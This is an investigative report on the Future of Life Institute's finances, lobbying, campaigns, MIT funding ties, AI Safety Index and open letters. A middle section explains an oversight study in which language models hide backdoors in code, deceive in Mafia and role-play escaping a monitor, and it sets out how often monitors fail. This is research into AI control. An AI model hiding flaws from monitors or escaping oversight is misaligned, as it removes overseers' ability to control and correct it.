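Lightcone's stated purpose is to support the mission of the Future of Life Foundation, mainly by making grants. Lightcone spent $10 million in 2022 and ended the year with $147.7 million. It received a further $6.5 million from FLI. This money almost certainly came in 2023, because the sum is too large to have been part of Lightcone's 2022 revenue and FLI did not list it for 2024. That would be about two-thirds of what FLI gave away that year.

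Lightcone has since sent money back to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose *Financial Statements* for 2025 show a $45.2 million grant from Lightcone that made up 99% of FLI's income. According to the auditors' notes, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sits on the boards of both Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation. Much of the $373 million was therefore a transfer of savings from one part of a group of charities to another, rather than grants to outside researchers. FLI says it relies on "funds functioning as an endowment".

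Large endowments are normal for universities and foundations, and FLI's makes it unusually free of outside pressure. FLI doesn't accept money from governments, big technology companies or AI developers. It also hardly depends on small donors. An earlier version of its *Finances* page put its 2024 income from individual and new donors at $85,000.

### Spending in 2024 and 2025

FLI's spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. The 2024 figure comes from the Form 990 on Siviq and the 2025 figure from the audited accounts, which use slightly different categories.

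| Spending | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grants | $7.46 million | 43% | $26.72 million | 58% |
| Salaries and benefits | $3.56 million | 20% | $5.02 million | 11% |
| Advertising (2025: marketing and communications) | $1.86 million | 11% | $5.79 million | 13% |
| Outside lobbying fees | $0.28 million | 2% | Not listed separately | – |
| Everything else | $4.24 million | 24% | $8.65 million | 19% |
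| Total | $17.40 million | 100% | $46.19 million | 100% |

Spending on publicity roughly tripled in 2025, but spending on grants rose faster, so campaigning did not simply replace grants.

Not all of FLI's grants pay for research, though. Its largest in 2024, $2.5 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, was for projects including Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy; Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI; and university research into the consequences of nuclear war. A further $619,861 went to nuclear war research through another intermediary, and $365,000 supported collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. FLI also gave $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, which holds conferences, and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists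 to investigate AI's effect on global risk.

Some small grants were only for advocacy. FLI gave $25,000 to the Future Coalition for "advocacy for a future with human-centered artificial intelligence" and, in an earlier year, $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy around the EU's AI Act. The larger grants are harder to classify because one payment can cover both a campaign group and a university laboratory.

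Spending on contractors was just as mixed. Mithril Security was the best-paid contractor of 2024, receiving $1.45 million for research and development on the security of computing hardware. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, was second with $1.12 million. Dentons, a law firm, received $439,130 for "strategic and lobbying consulting".

FLI attributes $8.9 million of its 2024 programme spending to grants and prizes, $3.9 million to education and outreach, and $3.0 million to policy research, outreach and advocacy. By this breakdown, grants and prizes still made up more than half of its programme spending.

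The 2025 accounts do not list the recipients of the $26.7 million in grants, so they don't show how much of the increase went to research. They do update the figures on directors' pay, again without names. FLI paid one board member $470,826 through its payroll and reported $333,185 in consulting fees to a board member.

### What a charity may spend on lobbying

FLI's lobbying spending is small, partly because the legal definition of lobbying is narrow. A 501(c)(3) charity lobbies directly when it tells legislators or their staff what it thinks of specific legislation. It engages in grassroots lobbying when it urges the public to contact legislators about such legislation. An advertisement that calls for AI regulation without mentioning a bill or asking viewers to contact anybody normally counts as neither.

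US law lets most charities choose between two limits. One is a vague rule that lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of their activities. The other, which FLI uses, is a formula based on what the charity spends on its charitable purposes in a year:

- 20% of the first $500,000
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of everything above that, up to a total allowance of $1 million

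For FLI's $17.4 million in 2024, the formula gives $100,000, $75,000, $50,000 and about $795,000. The total is slightly over the $1 million cap, so the allowance is $1 million. Only a quarter of that, $250,000, may go to grassroots lobbying. A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it exceeds a limit by more than 50% over a four-year period.

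FLI reported spending $401,201 on lobbying in 2024, all of it direct, according to its return on Siviq. That was 40% of the amount it was allowed to spend on lobbying and about 2% of its total spending. The lobbying figure included the $277,827 in outside fees, and the rest was presumably staff time and other costs. Dentons received more than FLI reported paying for all outside lobbying, so at least some of the firm's work must not have counted as lobbying. FLI's lobbying spending has grown every year since the gift, from $89,004 in 2021 to $293,683 in 2022 and $377,752 in 2023.

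Because of the cap, FLI's lobbying allowance could not rise even though its budget nearly tripled in 2025. A rich charity that wants more political influence has to put most of its extra money into activities the law doesn't count as lobbying, such as advertising, research, events and grants.

FLI can lobby only because it counts as a public charity. Private foundations, which typically get their money from one donor, face heavy taxes on nearly any lobbying. FLI also gets almost all its income from one source, but it qualifies as a public charity because it is a "supporting organisation" for the Future of Life Foundation. It counted all its 2024 spending as support for that foundation.

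### Staff and campaigns

FLI's first substantial salary went to a policy specialist. In 2021 it paid Jared Brown, its director of US and international policy, $124,136, nearly all of the $129,158 it spent on staff wages that year. By 2024 it had 29 employees. Its 2026 team page lists 20 policy staff, six people in communications and one grants manager.

The policy team includes a chief government affairs officer, a chief state affairs officer, a UN engagement lead and a "labor outreach and coalition builder", and another department has a faith liaison. Some of the policy team do research, such as the policy researcher and the head of work on computing security, so not everyone on it can be counted as a campaigner. Headcount also understates grantmaking, because a grants manager and a few colleagues can distribute many millions of dollars, while persuading governments takes many people.

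The campaigns became more visible from late 2025. That autumn FLI gathered signatures for a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It then launched "Protect What's Human", an $8 million advertising campaign (Combs, 2026). In one 60-second advertisement, the narrator warns that machines cannot raise children. Another includes the line "our hands built America" and ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI". The campaign's endorsers included Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son's suicide and later settled with them.

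The $8 million was more than FLI spent on all its marketing and communications in 2025 and over four times what it spent on advertising in 2024. *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, an AFP report published in Dawn, said the advertisements targeted voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI said it chose those states because people there were already feeling AI's economic effects. All five also held US Senate elections that November. The advertisements Combs described urged regulation without mentioning any candidates.

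In March 2026 FLI helped assemble a coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. According to Dawn, the declaration has 34 principles under five themes, such as keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrations of power. Some are specific demands on lawmakers, including a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, compulsory labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Tegmark helped coordinate the project and presented it to the press as an alternative to the AI companies' "race to replace" people.

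FLI followed this with the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting of leaders and campaigners in Washington. It has published budgets for the advertisements but not for the declaration or the assembly. FLI also works directly with politicians. According to an FLI announcement, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies in March 2026 to develop, with FLI's help, a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI.

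FLI also continues its research. It published a summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices, and lists it under "Policy & Research". But its home page now opens with the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and includes a photograph of Tegmark at DeSantis's round table on AI policy. In its 2025 accounts, FLI still describes itself as a body that supports research and gives grants to research teams.

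Holding office at FLI therefore involves different work than it did in 2015. Tegmark was then helping to decide which academics received money, and the people most likely to object were rejected applicants. As chair, he now asks legislators and voters to take sides on contested questions. Dawn reported fierce criticism of FLI from leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House, who accuse it of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

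### Buterin's objection

On 13 March 2026 Buterin, FLI's largest donor, published a post on X to distance himself from the institute's current approach. He wrote that in 2021 FLI had shown him a "comprehensive roadmap" that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as efforts to promote peace and help people find out what is true. Since then, he said, the institute had turned to cultural and political action.

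Buterin also reported FLI's reasons for the change. According to CryptoPotato's summary, FLI told him that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) had become much more pressing since 2021, and that the institute needed to counter the large AI companies' lobbying budgets.

Buterin worries that heavily funded political campaigns can backfire and may "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile". He gave the example of biosafety, where he said FLI's main approach was to build safeguards into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. He considers this approach weak because people can get around the safeguards. He argued that governments that rely on them anyway may be tempted to ban open-source AI, and then to help one trusted company dominate the world. He prefers defensive technology and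 said he had recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and related systems.

Buterin was predicting where FLI's approach could lead, and he didn't say that FLI wants a single dominant company. He disagrees with FLI mostly about methods. In the same post, he praised the declaration FLI promoted that month, which opposes concentrated power, as a "very good philosophical path forward", according to Bitcoinist.

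He is partly right that FLI changed direction. Its big public campaigns of 2025 and 2026 were all about AI, and their scale was new. But FLI already had a paid policy director and was lobbying in the year he made his gift. It also kept funding other parts of the roadmap he remembers. In 2024 it was still paying for research on nuclear war, and Kindora lists three grants totaling $8.3 million to the Improve the News Foundation for better information and "truth-finding tools".

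## Money and research results passing between FLI and MIT

FLI has given modest amounts to research at MIT since at least 2018. The largest payment with an FLI connection came from Jaan Tallinn, one of its board members, who personally gave $1 million for Max Tegmark's research group in 2023. Research results have passed from MIT to FLI. While he was FLI's president, Tegmark took an idea from a paper he wrote with three MIT students and made it a public demand on AI companies.

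### FLI's grants and fellowships at MIT

MIT was not prominent in FLI's first grant round. In its 2015 press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, FLI highlighted projects at Berkeley, Oxford, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but none at MIT. FLI also recommended $1.5 million for a research centre at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Three years later FLI divided another $2 million of Elon Musk's donation among ten projects. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists one at MIT, a $150,000 grant to the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. Seven of the ten grants were larger. Tenenbaum's abstract, in the Future of Life Institute's *Reverse Engineering Fair Cooperation*, is about how members of a team coordinate their plans when nobody directs them and communication takes effort.

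A larger grant, unrelated to AI, went to Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist at MIT. The Future of Life Institute's *Halogen-catalyzed reactions on smoke destroy the ozone layer after regional nuclear war* gives the amount as $283,857. Earlier studies of regional nuclear war had looked at how smoke and nitrogen compounds could deplete the ozone layer. Solomon proposed to include the chlorine, bromine and possibly iodine that burning cities would release from plastics, insulation and flame retardants. The money came from a $3 million programme on the effects of nuclear war, which Akhil announced in *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022).

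FLI also supports individual researchers through fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page lists Stephen Casper of MIT in the class of 2022, and its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page lists Peter S. Park of MIT in the class of 2023. Neither page names a supervisor or laboratory. Seven of the 19 fellows on the two pages are at Berkeley, so MIT is not the main beneficiary.

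FLI's list of results from Casper's fellowship includes papers on provoking language models into harmful output, which helps developers find weaknesses. It also includes a survey of the limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers.

| Recipient at MIT | Date | Who gave the money | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
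| Josh Tenenbaum | 2018 | FLI, from Musk's donation | $150,000 | Cooperation without central planning |
| Susan Solomon | 2022 or later | FLI | $283,857 | Nuclear war and the ozone layer |
| Stephen Casper | Class of 2022 | FLI (Buterin fellowship) | Five years' tuition and fees, plus $40,000 a year | Doctorate in AI safety |
| Peter S. Park | Class of 2023 | FLI (Buterin fellowship) | $80,000 a year | Postdoctoral research in AI safety |
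| Tegmark's group | 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,000,000 | General support |

The fellowship amounts are FLI's current rates, and each fellow also gets $10,000 for research costs. Casper and Park may have had different terms. FLI may also have only partly funded some early fellows, because Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that supports work on AI risk, split the funding equally with FLI for fellows who held awards from both in 2022.

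At current rates, five years of Casper's stipend and one year of Park's would come to $280,000. The two project grants bring the total to about $714,000, before tuition and research costs. FLI gave away $9.9 million in 2023 alone. The list of MIT recipients may be incomplete, because public databases don't name the recipients of a large part of the money FLI gave away in 2022.

Open Philanthropy has given MIT far more than FLI has. It recommended $13.3 million over four years for Neil Thompson's research at MIT on trends in AI and computing and their effects. It also lists grants of $2.9 million in 2023 and $3.6 million in 2025 for MIT research on AI trends. If FLI's funding gave it influence over AI research at MIT, Open Philanthropy would presumably have much more.

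### Tallinn's gift and other sources of money

The closest financial link between FLI's leaders and Tegmark's own research is Tallinn's gift. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which advises wealthy donors on grants, reported it in the results of a round in which Tallinn and FLI were funders. Six advisers each estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant organisation, and an algorithm turned their estimates into proposed grants. Tallinn and FLI could choose how far to trust each adviser and make grants that the process had not endorsed.

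The advisers in the process proposed $223,000 for Tegmark's group, all of it from Tallinn. But Tallinn had already awarded the group $1 million "unilaterally", and that award, the largest single amount in the fund's table of grants, replaced the smaller one. The advisers' proposal shows that people other than Tallinn also supported funding the group, though at less than a quarter of the amount he gave.

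FLI gave MIT nothing in that round, so the million dollars was not an FLI grant. FLI's listed grants, about $1.5 million in all, went to four other organisations. The largest was $769,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The million dollars still connects FLI's board with Tegmark's research, because Tallinn sits on that board and Tegmark chairs it.

The money went to MIT rather than to Tegmark personally, so it does not count toward the income total under MIT's conflict-of-interest rules. A professor can still come to depend on such a gift to pay for students and computing. The fund lists the gift's purpose only as "general support", so it is hard to connect the money with any particular piece of research.

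Tegmark's other nonprofits have less visible links to research at MIT. FLI runs the Buterin fellowships in partnership with one of them, the Beneficial AI Foundation, so the foundation may have helped pay for a fellow at MIT. FLI does not say how the partners divide the cost or when the partnership began. Tegmark also founded the Improve the News Foundation, and FLI lists detecting news bias with machine learning among his research interests. His interests and the foundation's work are similar, but that alone doesn't show that the foundation paid MIT.

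Papers normally acknowledge their funders at the end, so readers can check who paid for a particular piece of research. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges funding only from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. The agency supported the work through the Institute for Artificial Intelligence & Fundamental Interactions, one of Tegmark's two research centres, and paid for Joshua Engels's graduate fellowship. Tegmark, the paper's fourth author, later based a demand to AI companies on it, so in this case public money, not FLI's, paid for the research behind the campaigning. The group's other papers may have different funders.

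### What the oversight paper measured

Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. If it works, people could use a system they trust to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check an even stronger one, until they could control systems far more capable than themselves. Engels and colleagues wanted to know how often such a scheme would succeed.

They treated oversight as a contest between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Language models played both parts in four games:

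- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, the Guard, decides which is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** one model hides a flaw in a computer program, and another inspects the program for anything suspicious.
- **Wargames:** an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model narrates the events and decides whether the AI escaped.

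The researchers then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

A model that is better in general is not always better at a particular game, so the researchers compared each model's game ratings with its general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat as its general rating rose until it could follow the game, then to rise steadily, and to level off once it played perfectly. Results from a simple counting game fit this pattern fairly well.

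The four oversight games gave different results. In Debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters had no clear advantage. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better.

### From game results to a chain of overseers

Engels and colleagues used the ratings to calculate how a chain of overseers might perform. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied together the Guard's chances of winning at each step.

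An example shows why a chain can help. Suppose the most powerful system is 1,000 points above the first Guard in general ability but only 400 points better at the game, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides. The first Guard would have a 9% chance of success if it oversaw that system directly. But a Guard with the same general ability as a Houdini would be 600 points better at the game.

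Five steps of 200 points each use that advantage. At each step, the Houdini is 200 points above its Guard in general ability, so the Guard is still 400 points better at the game and wins ten times in eleven. The chance that the Guard wins at every step is about 62%. Adding many more steps would eventually lower this chance, because the Guard could lose at each one.

The researchers used the ratings from their experiments to estimate the best achievable success rate when the final system is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates generally fell as this gap grew.

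The 51.7% figure for Debate is barely above chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

None of these percentages is a forecast for a real superintelligence. The researchers told models to deceive, and a model that acts out an escape in a story may be unable to carry out a real one. They tested one step of oversight at a time and assumed the steps were independent, though in practice an early mistake could make later ones more likely. They also assumed trends among existing models would continue in a straight line. Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call for tests in more realistic settings.

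### The Compton constant

In their conclusion, Engels and colleagues named the probability that humans lose control of superintelligence the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the project that built the first atomic bomb. According to a story the researchers call apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test because he and his colleagues had estimated the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at less than three in 100,000.

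Engels and colleagues did not publish their own estimate of the danger. They cited opinions ranging from Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers it negligible, to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who puts it at 10% to 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who they say treats loss of control as the default outcome. They suggested that better experiments of the same type could eventually produce an estimate.

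They also pointed out that repeated risks add up. If people made one attempt at oversight a year, each with a 10% chance of permanent failure, the chance of still being in control would fall to 50% after about six and a half years. Making attempts less often would help, as would making each one safer.

The paper dealt with how to estimate a probability, but Tegmark went further in public by saying that companies had to calculate it. PC Gamer reported that he had put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90%, and quoted him as saying that companies building superintelligence "need to also calculate the Compton constant". He argued that if several companies agreed on a standard way to calculate it, the results would create political pressure for safety measures.

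Improve the News, another of Tegmark's organisations, also reported the demand. Its article *AI Firms Urged to Assess Risks to Prevent Loss of Control* lists the demand under the heading "Establishment-critical narrative", which presents it as one point of view. FLI has funded the foundation behind the site. Outlets with no such connection also reported the demand, so the article doesn't show that Tegmark arranged the coverage.

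The numbers in this story have very different foundations:

| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| How often one existing model beat another in the four games | Measured in experiments |
| 9.4% to 51.7% success for chains of overseers at a 400-point gap | Modelled from the measured ratings |
| 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity | Tegmark's own estimate |

The success rate in Wargames was 9.4%, which means a failure rate of 90.6%. That is easy to confuse with Tegmark's 90%, but it applies to only one game and one gap in ability. Estimating the chance of losing control of superintelligence would also require knowing how large the real gap will be, whether companies will rely on this kind of oversight, and whether a failure could be reversed. The experiments don't establish any of this, though Tegmark may have other good reasons for his figure.

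His demand doesn't depend on that figure. Someone who thought the true probability was 1% could still want companies to calculate and publish it, since regulators already expect numerical safety targets for aircraft and nuclear reactors. But nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate it, so a company could choose easy tests and report a reassuring number, or an outside group could choose hard ones and report an alarming one.

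### The AI Safety Index

FLI also uses expert judgement to put public pressure on companies through its AI Safety Index. The first edition, in November 2024, graded six companies. Hardin (2025) announced a second edition in July 2025 that covered seven, and by July 2026 the index covered nine.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and existential safety. The evidence comes from public documents and a survey that companies can answer. Seven volunteer reviewers give each company a letter grade in each area and decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves. FLI averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

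None of the seven reviewers in 2026 works at MIT. They are David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford, Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the campaign group Encode. In 2026, at least, MIT's connection with the index came through Tegmark's position at FLI rather than through the reviewers who gave the grades.

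| Company | Overall grade | Average score | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences because FLI rounds down. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. It would have kept its C+ from the winter edition if a single reviewer had marked it a third of a letter higher in every area. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The large differences, such as the one between Anthropic and Mistral, are more informative, and so is the low standard across all the companies on existential safety.

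The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems approached certain danger levels. Axios led with this finding in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which implied that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had anything lasting to replace them. FLI makes a similar argument for regulation.

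FLI says the index aims to change companies' behaviour by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Some of FLI's recommendations are political, such as that OpenAI and Google DeepMind bring their public policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments. When Fortune (2025) covered the previous edition, Tegmark explained the results, and the magazine introduced him as both an MIT professor and FLI's president.

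FLI calls the panel independent, and the reviewers work for other organisations. But two of them, Revanur and Russell, lead groups that FLI's 2024 grants were meant to benefit, and Russell has also been an FLI adviser. The panel is therefore more independent of the AI companies than of FLI. These ties don't show that either reviewer graded unfairly, and neither could set a grade alone.

### Biased research or neglected questions

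A funder can influence research by choosing which questions to pay for, even if it does not ask for a particular answer. The Buterin fellowships support work on existential risk from AI. They exclude research on lesser harms, such as self-driving car crashes, unless it is part of a plan to prevent existential catastrophe. Researchers who think such a catastrophe is too unlikely to study have little reason to apply.

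As a condition of the fellowships, the Future of Life Institute also asks fellows to promise half of their gross pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that is racing to build human-level or superhuman AI and isn't pushing for strong binding regulation. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. FLI says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest", and the condition does make fellows less likely to go easy on a future employer. But it also creates a financial incentive that favours FLI's view of those companies. Casper and Park may have accepted their fellowships before FLI introduced the condition.

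Tegmark's two roles create a different risk. Anyone who has told the public that AI will probably escape human control would find it awkward to publish evidence that oversight works well. Researchers whose employers sell AI, and who have told the public that it is safe, would have the same difficulty publishing evidence that oversight fails.

The opposing view is that FLI funds questions that others ignore. Open Philanthropy described the 2015 round as the first set of grant opportunities explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist, said the programme "fills a gap" in international funding. Neither was disinterested, since Open Philanthropy contributed money to the round and Rossi received one of the grants. Still, the claim that the round was the first is easy to check, and funding for AI safety was scarce at the time.

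The argument is weaker for AI safety now that other funders spend millions on AI research at MIT alone. It is still strong for Solomon's project. Few funders are likely to want research on how burning plastics would affect the ozone layer after a nuclear war, and the results would not obviously help FLI's AI campaign.

FLI's rules also allow some dissent, since its definition of eligible research includes arguments that the technical problems the field has chosen to work on are "misguided". The oversight paper reports several reassuring findings that researchers who only wanted to alarm people could have played down, including that stronger judges did better in Debate and that stronger models were no better at hiding the flaws they wrote.

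Comparing the researchers FLI funded with those it rejected could show which view is closer to the truth. FLI turned down most of its applicants in 2015, and some must have come close to winning. If those people studied the same questions without FLI's money and reached similar conclusions, the grants probably did little to steer the research. If they moved to other subjects, the grants did affect which questions people studied, though that would fit both views. It would be stronger evidence of bias if funded and unfunded researchers systematically gave different answers to the same question.

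The best test of the oversight paper would be for a team with no connection to FLI or the AI companies to choose its own games and publish its predictions before running them. Much higher success rates would suggest that the original choice of games had greatly affected the results, whatever the reason for that choice. The index would be easier to test. A second panel, chosen by someone other than FLI, could grade the same evidence without seeing the first panel's marks. FLI could also release the individual grades without names, marking only which reviewers had financial ties to it, so anyone could check whether those reviewers were harsher than the rest.

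## MIT affiliations on FLI's open letters and in news coverage

Most people who have seen MIT's name beside FLI's probably saw it under an open letter or in a news report. People who sign open letters usually list their job and employer. In 2015, FLI used an open letter to call for research on making AI safe and useful. In March 2023, FLI called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence. MIT academics signed all three letters as individuals, and there is no sign that MIT itself took a position on any of them.

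### From draft to signature

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Everyone else first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. Apart from Tegmark, who was then FLI's president, the MIT signatories probably did not contribute to the wording.

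In the weeks before publication, FLI privately asked hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures to sign, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the signatories. After that, anybody could sign through FLI's website.

The Future of Life Institute (2016) says on the signatory page of the 2015 letter that every signature it publishes must pass email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by its data vetting team. FLI marks a signature as "verified" only after also contacting the person directly or finding a public declaration that they signed.

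These checks mainly test whether a person really signed. FLI doesn't mention verifying signatories' employers or requiring a work email address. A reviewer might notice an implausible job, but someone who had left MIT a year earlier could easily still be listed with an MIT affiliation.

Most entries on the 2023 letter follow a rough pattern of name, employer, job title and honours. Some people list five prizes and others give only a name, which suggests that signatories mostly wrote their own descriptions. Many open letters state that affiliations are "for identification only", meaning that the employers haven't endorsed the letter. FLI's PDF of the 2023 letter has no such statement. MIT lets professors identify themselves by their affiliation, so its academics could properly sign without one, but it would have helped readers who don't know the convention.

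The PDF, which FLI made on 5 May 2023, lists 111 names as a sample of "the most prominent signatories". It begins with the computer scientists Bengio, Russell and Bart Selman, followed by Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. All five of FLI's founders are among the first 31 names, and two of its staff come directly after them.

### The request for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public pause that included all the main developers and that outsiders could verify. If companies didn't agree to one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

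The laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would then audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. They did not ask for a halt to AI research in general, and existing products could stay on the market.

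GPT-4's power has no agreed unit of measurement, so the request was hard to interpret literally. FLI answered that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, which it did not specify.

The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March. By 5 May it had 27,565, and FLI's website now lists 31,810. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 that spring, a figure that may include signatures FLI had received but not yet checked.

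Tegmark is listed 17th in the Future of Life Institute's PDF, directly above Anthony Aguirre. His entry gives his research centre first, as the "MIT Center for Artificial Intelligence & Fundamental Interactions", followed by his physics professorship and his presidency of FLI. The centre's name is slightly wrong, since it is an institute and doesn't have "MIT" in its title. Since FLI published a small mistake in its own president's affiliation, it probably published others further down the list.

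### Counting the MIT names

An anonymous blog post, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), reproduces the 1,341 entries on FLI's list as of March 2023. Seventeen give MIT or its Media Lab as a current affiliation. This count leaves out MIT graduates who work elsewhere, people with only a fellowship or mentoring role, and researchers at the Broad Institute, a biomedical centre associated with MIT and Harvard.

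| Position given | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Professor | 6 |
| Researcher or postdoctoral researcher | 4 |
| Doctoral student | 3 |
| Other job (bookseller, media designer) | 2 |
| No position | 1 |
| Probable joke (doctoral student in "Pugilism") | 1 |

The six professors are Tegmark, the physicist Pablo Jarillo-Herrero, Pattie Maes of the Media Lab, the engineer George Verghese, the computer scientist Phillip Isola and the linguist Donca Steriade. Not all were AI specialists, although Isola studies machine learning and the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, lists Maes among the "AI Scientists" who signed its own statement that year.

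The 17 MIT entries make up about 1.3% of the copied list. By the same method, the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University have about a dozen each. MIT was well represented but did not dominate, as might be expected of a large technical university with a professor running the campaign. At least five of the 17 belonged to the Media Lab, so some of them may have heard about the letter from colleagues there rather than from Tegmark.

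The true number of MIT signatories is higher, because the blog copied the list early. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, is missing from the copy but is 51st in FLI's PDF. He and Tegmark are the only two of the 111 prominent names with an MIT affiliation. Struckman and Kupiec also interviewed Samuel Tenka, an MIT doctoral student who doesn't appear in the copy. Acemoglu brings the number of MIT professors known to have signed to seven, out of roughly 1,000. Not signing is weak evidence of what the rest thought, since many may never have seen the letter or may avoid signing petitions of any kind.

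### The false signatures

Some of the early signatures on the letter were false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* cited a Vice report that they included those of Xi Jinping, China's president, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun's name mattered more for the letter's credibility because people who didn't know his views could plausibly have believed he had signed, while nobody was likely to believe that Xi had.

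In its FAQs of 31 March, FLI blamed the false signatures on people sharing the letter on social media before its embargo ended. It said some names were "incorrectly and maliciously added" before it was ready to publish widely. FLI said it had improved its process and that all the names at the top of the list were genuine. PC Gamer reported that FLI had begun to verify each new signatory.

The assurance about the top of the list didn't cover everyone below it. The copied list contains neither LeCun nor Xi, so the blogger probably copied it after FLI removed them. But it still includes the boxing student at number 779, several people who appear twice, and two people who are both described as a retired senator with a Stanford doctorate. The blogger could have introduced some of these errors, but a reviewer at FLI should have caught the joke.

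The mistakes affect the MIT count only slightly. Isola, Joseph Kwon and Camilo Rojas, who all gave MIT affiliations, confirmed that they had signed when they discussed their reasons with Struckman and Kupiec. Nobody has reported that any of the MIT professors' signatures was false. FLI gives an email address for anyone whose name was added to the letter by mistake.

### What the signatories thought they were signing

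Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, both MIT students, wrote their study for a course on applying data science and AI that Alfred Spector taught in spring 2023. The study was not peer reviewed. They emailed the first 100 signatories whose addresses they could find, and added nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT because they expected messages from MIT addresses to get through. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. People without time for an interview could fill in a form.

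These numbers suggest that around 43 of the emails went to people with MIT links. That is far more than the 17 entries in the copied list, so the students may have included graduates or worked from a longer list. It also means MIT people probably made up a larger share of the sample than of all signatories.

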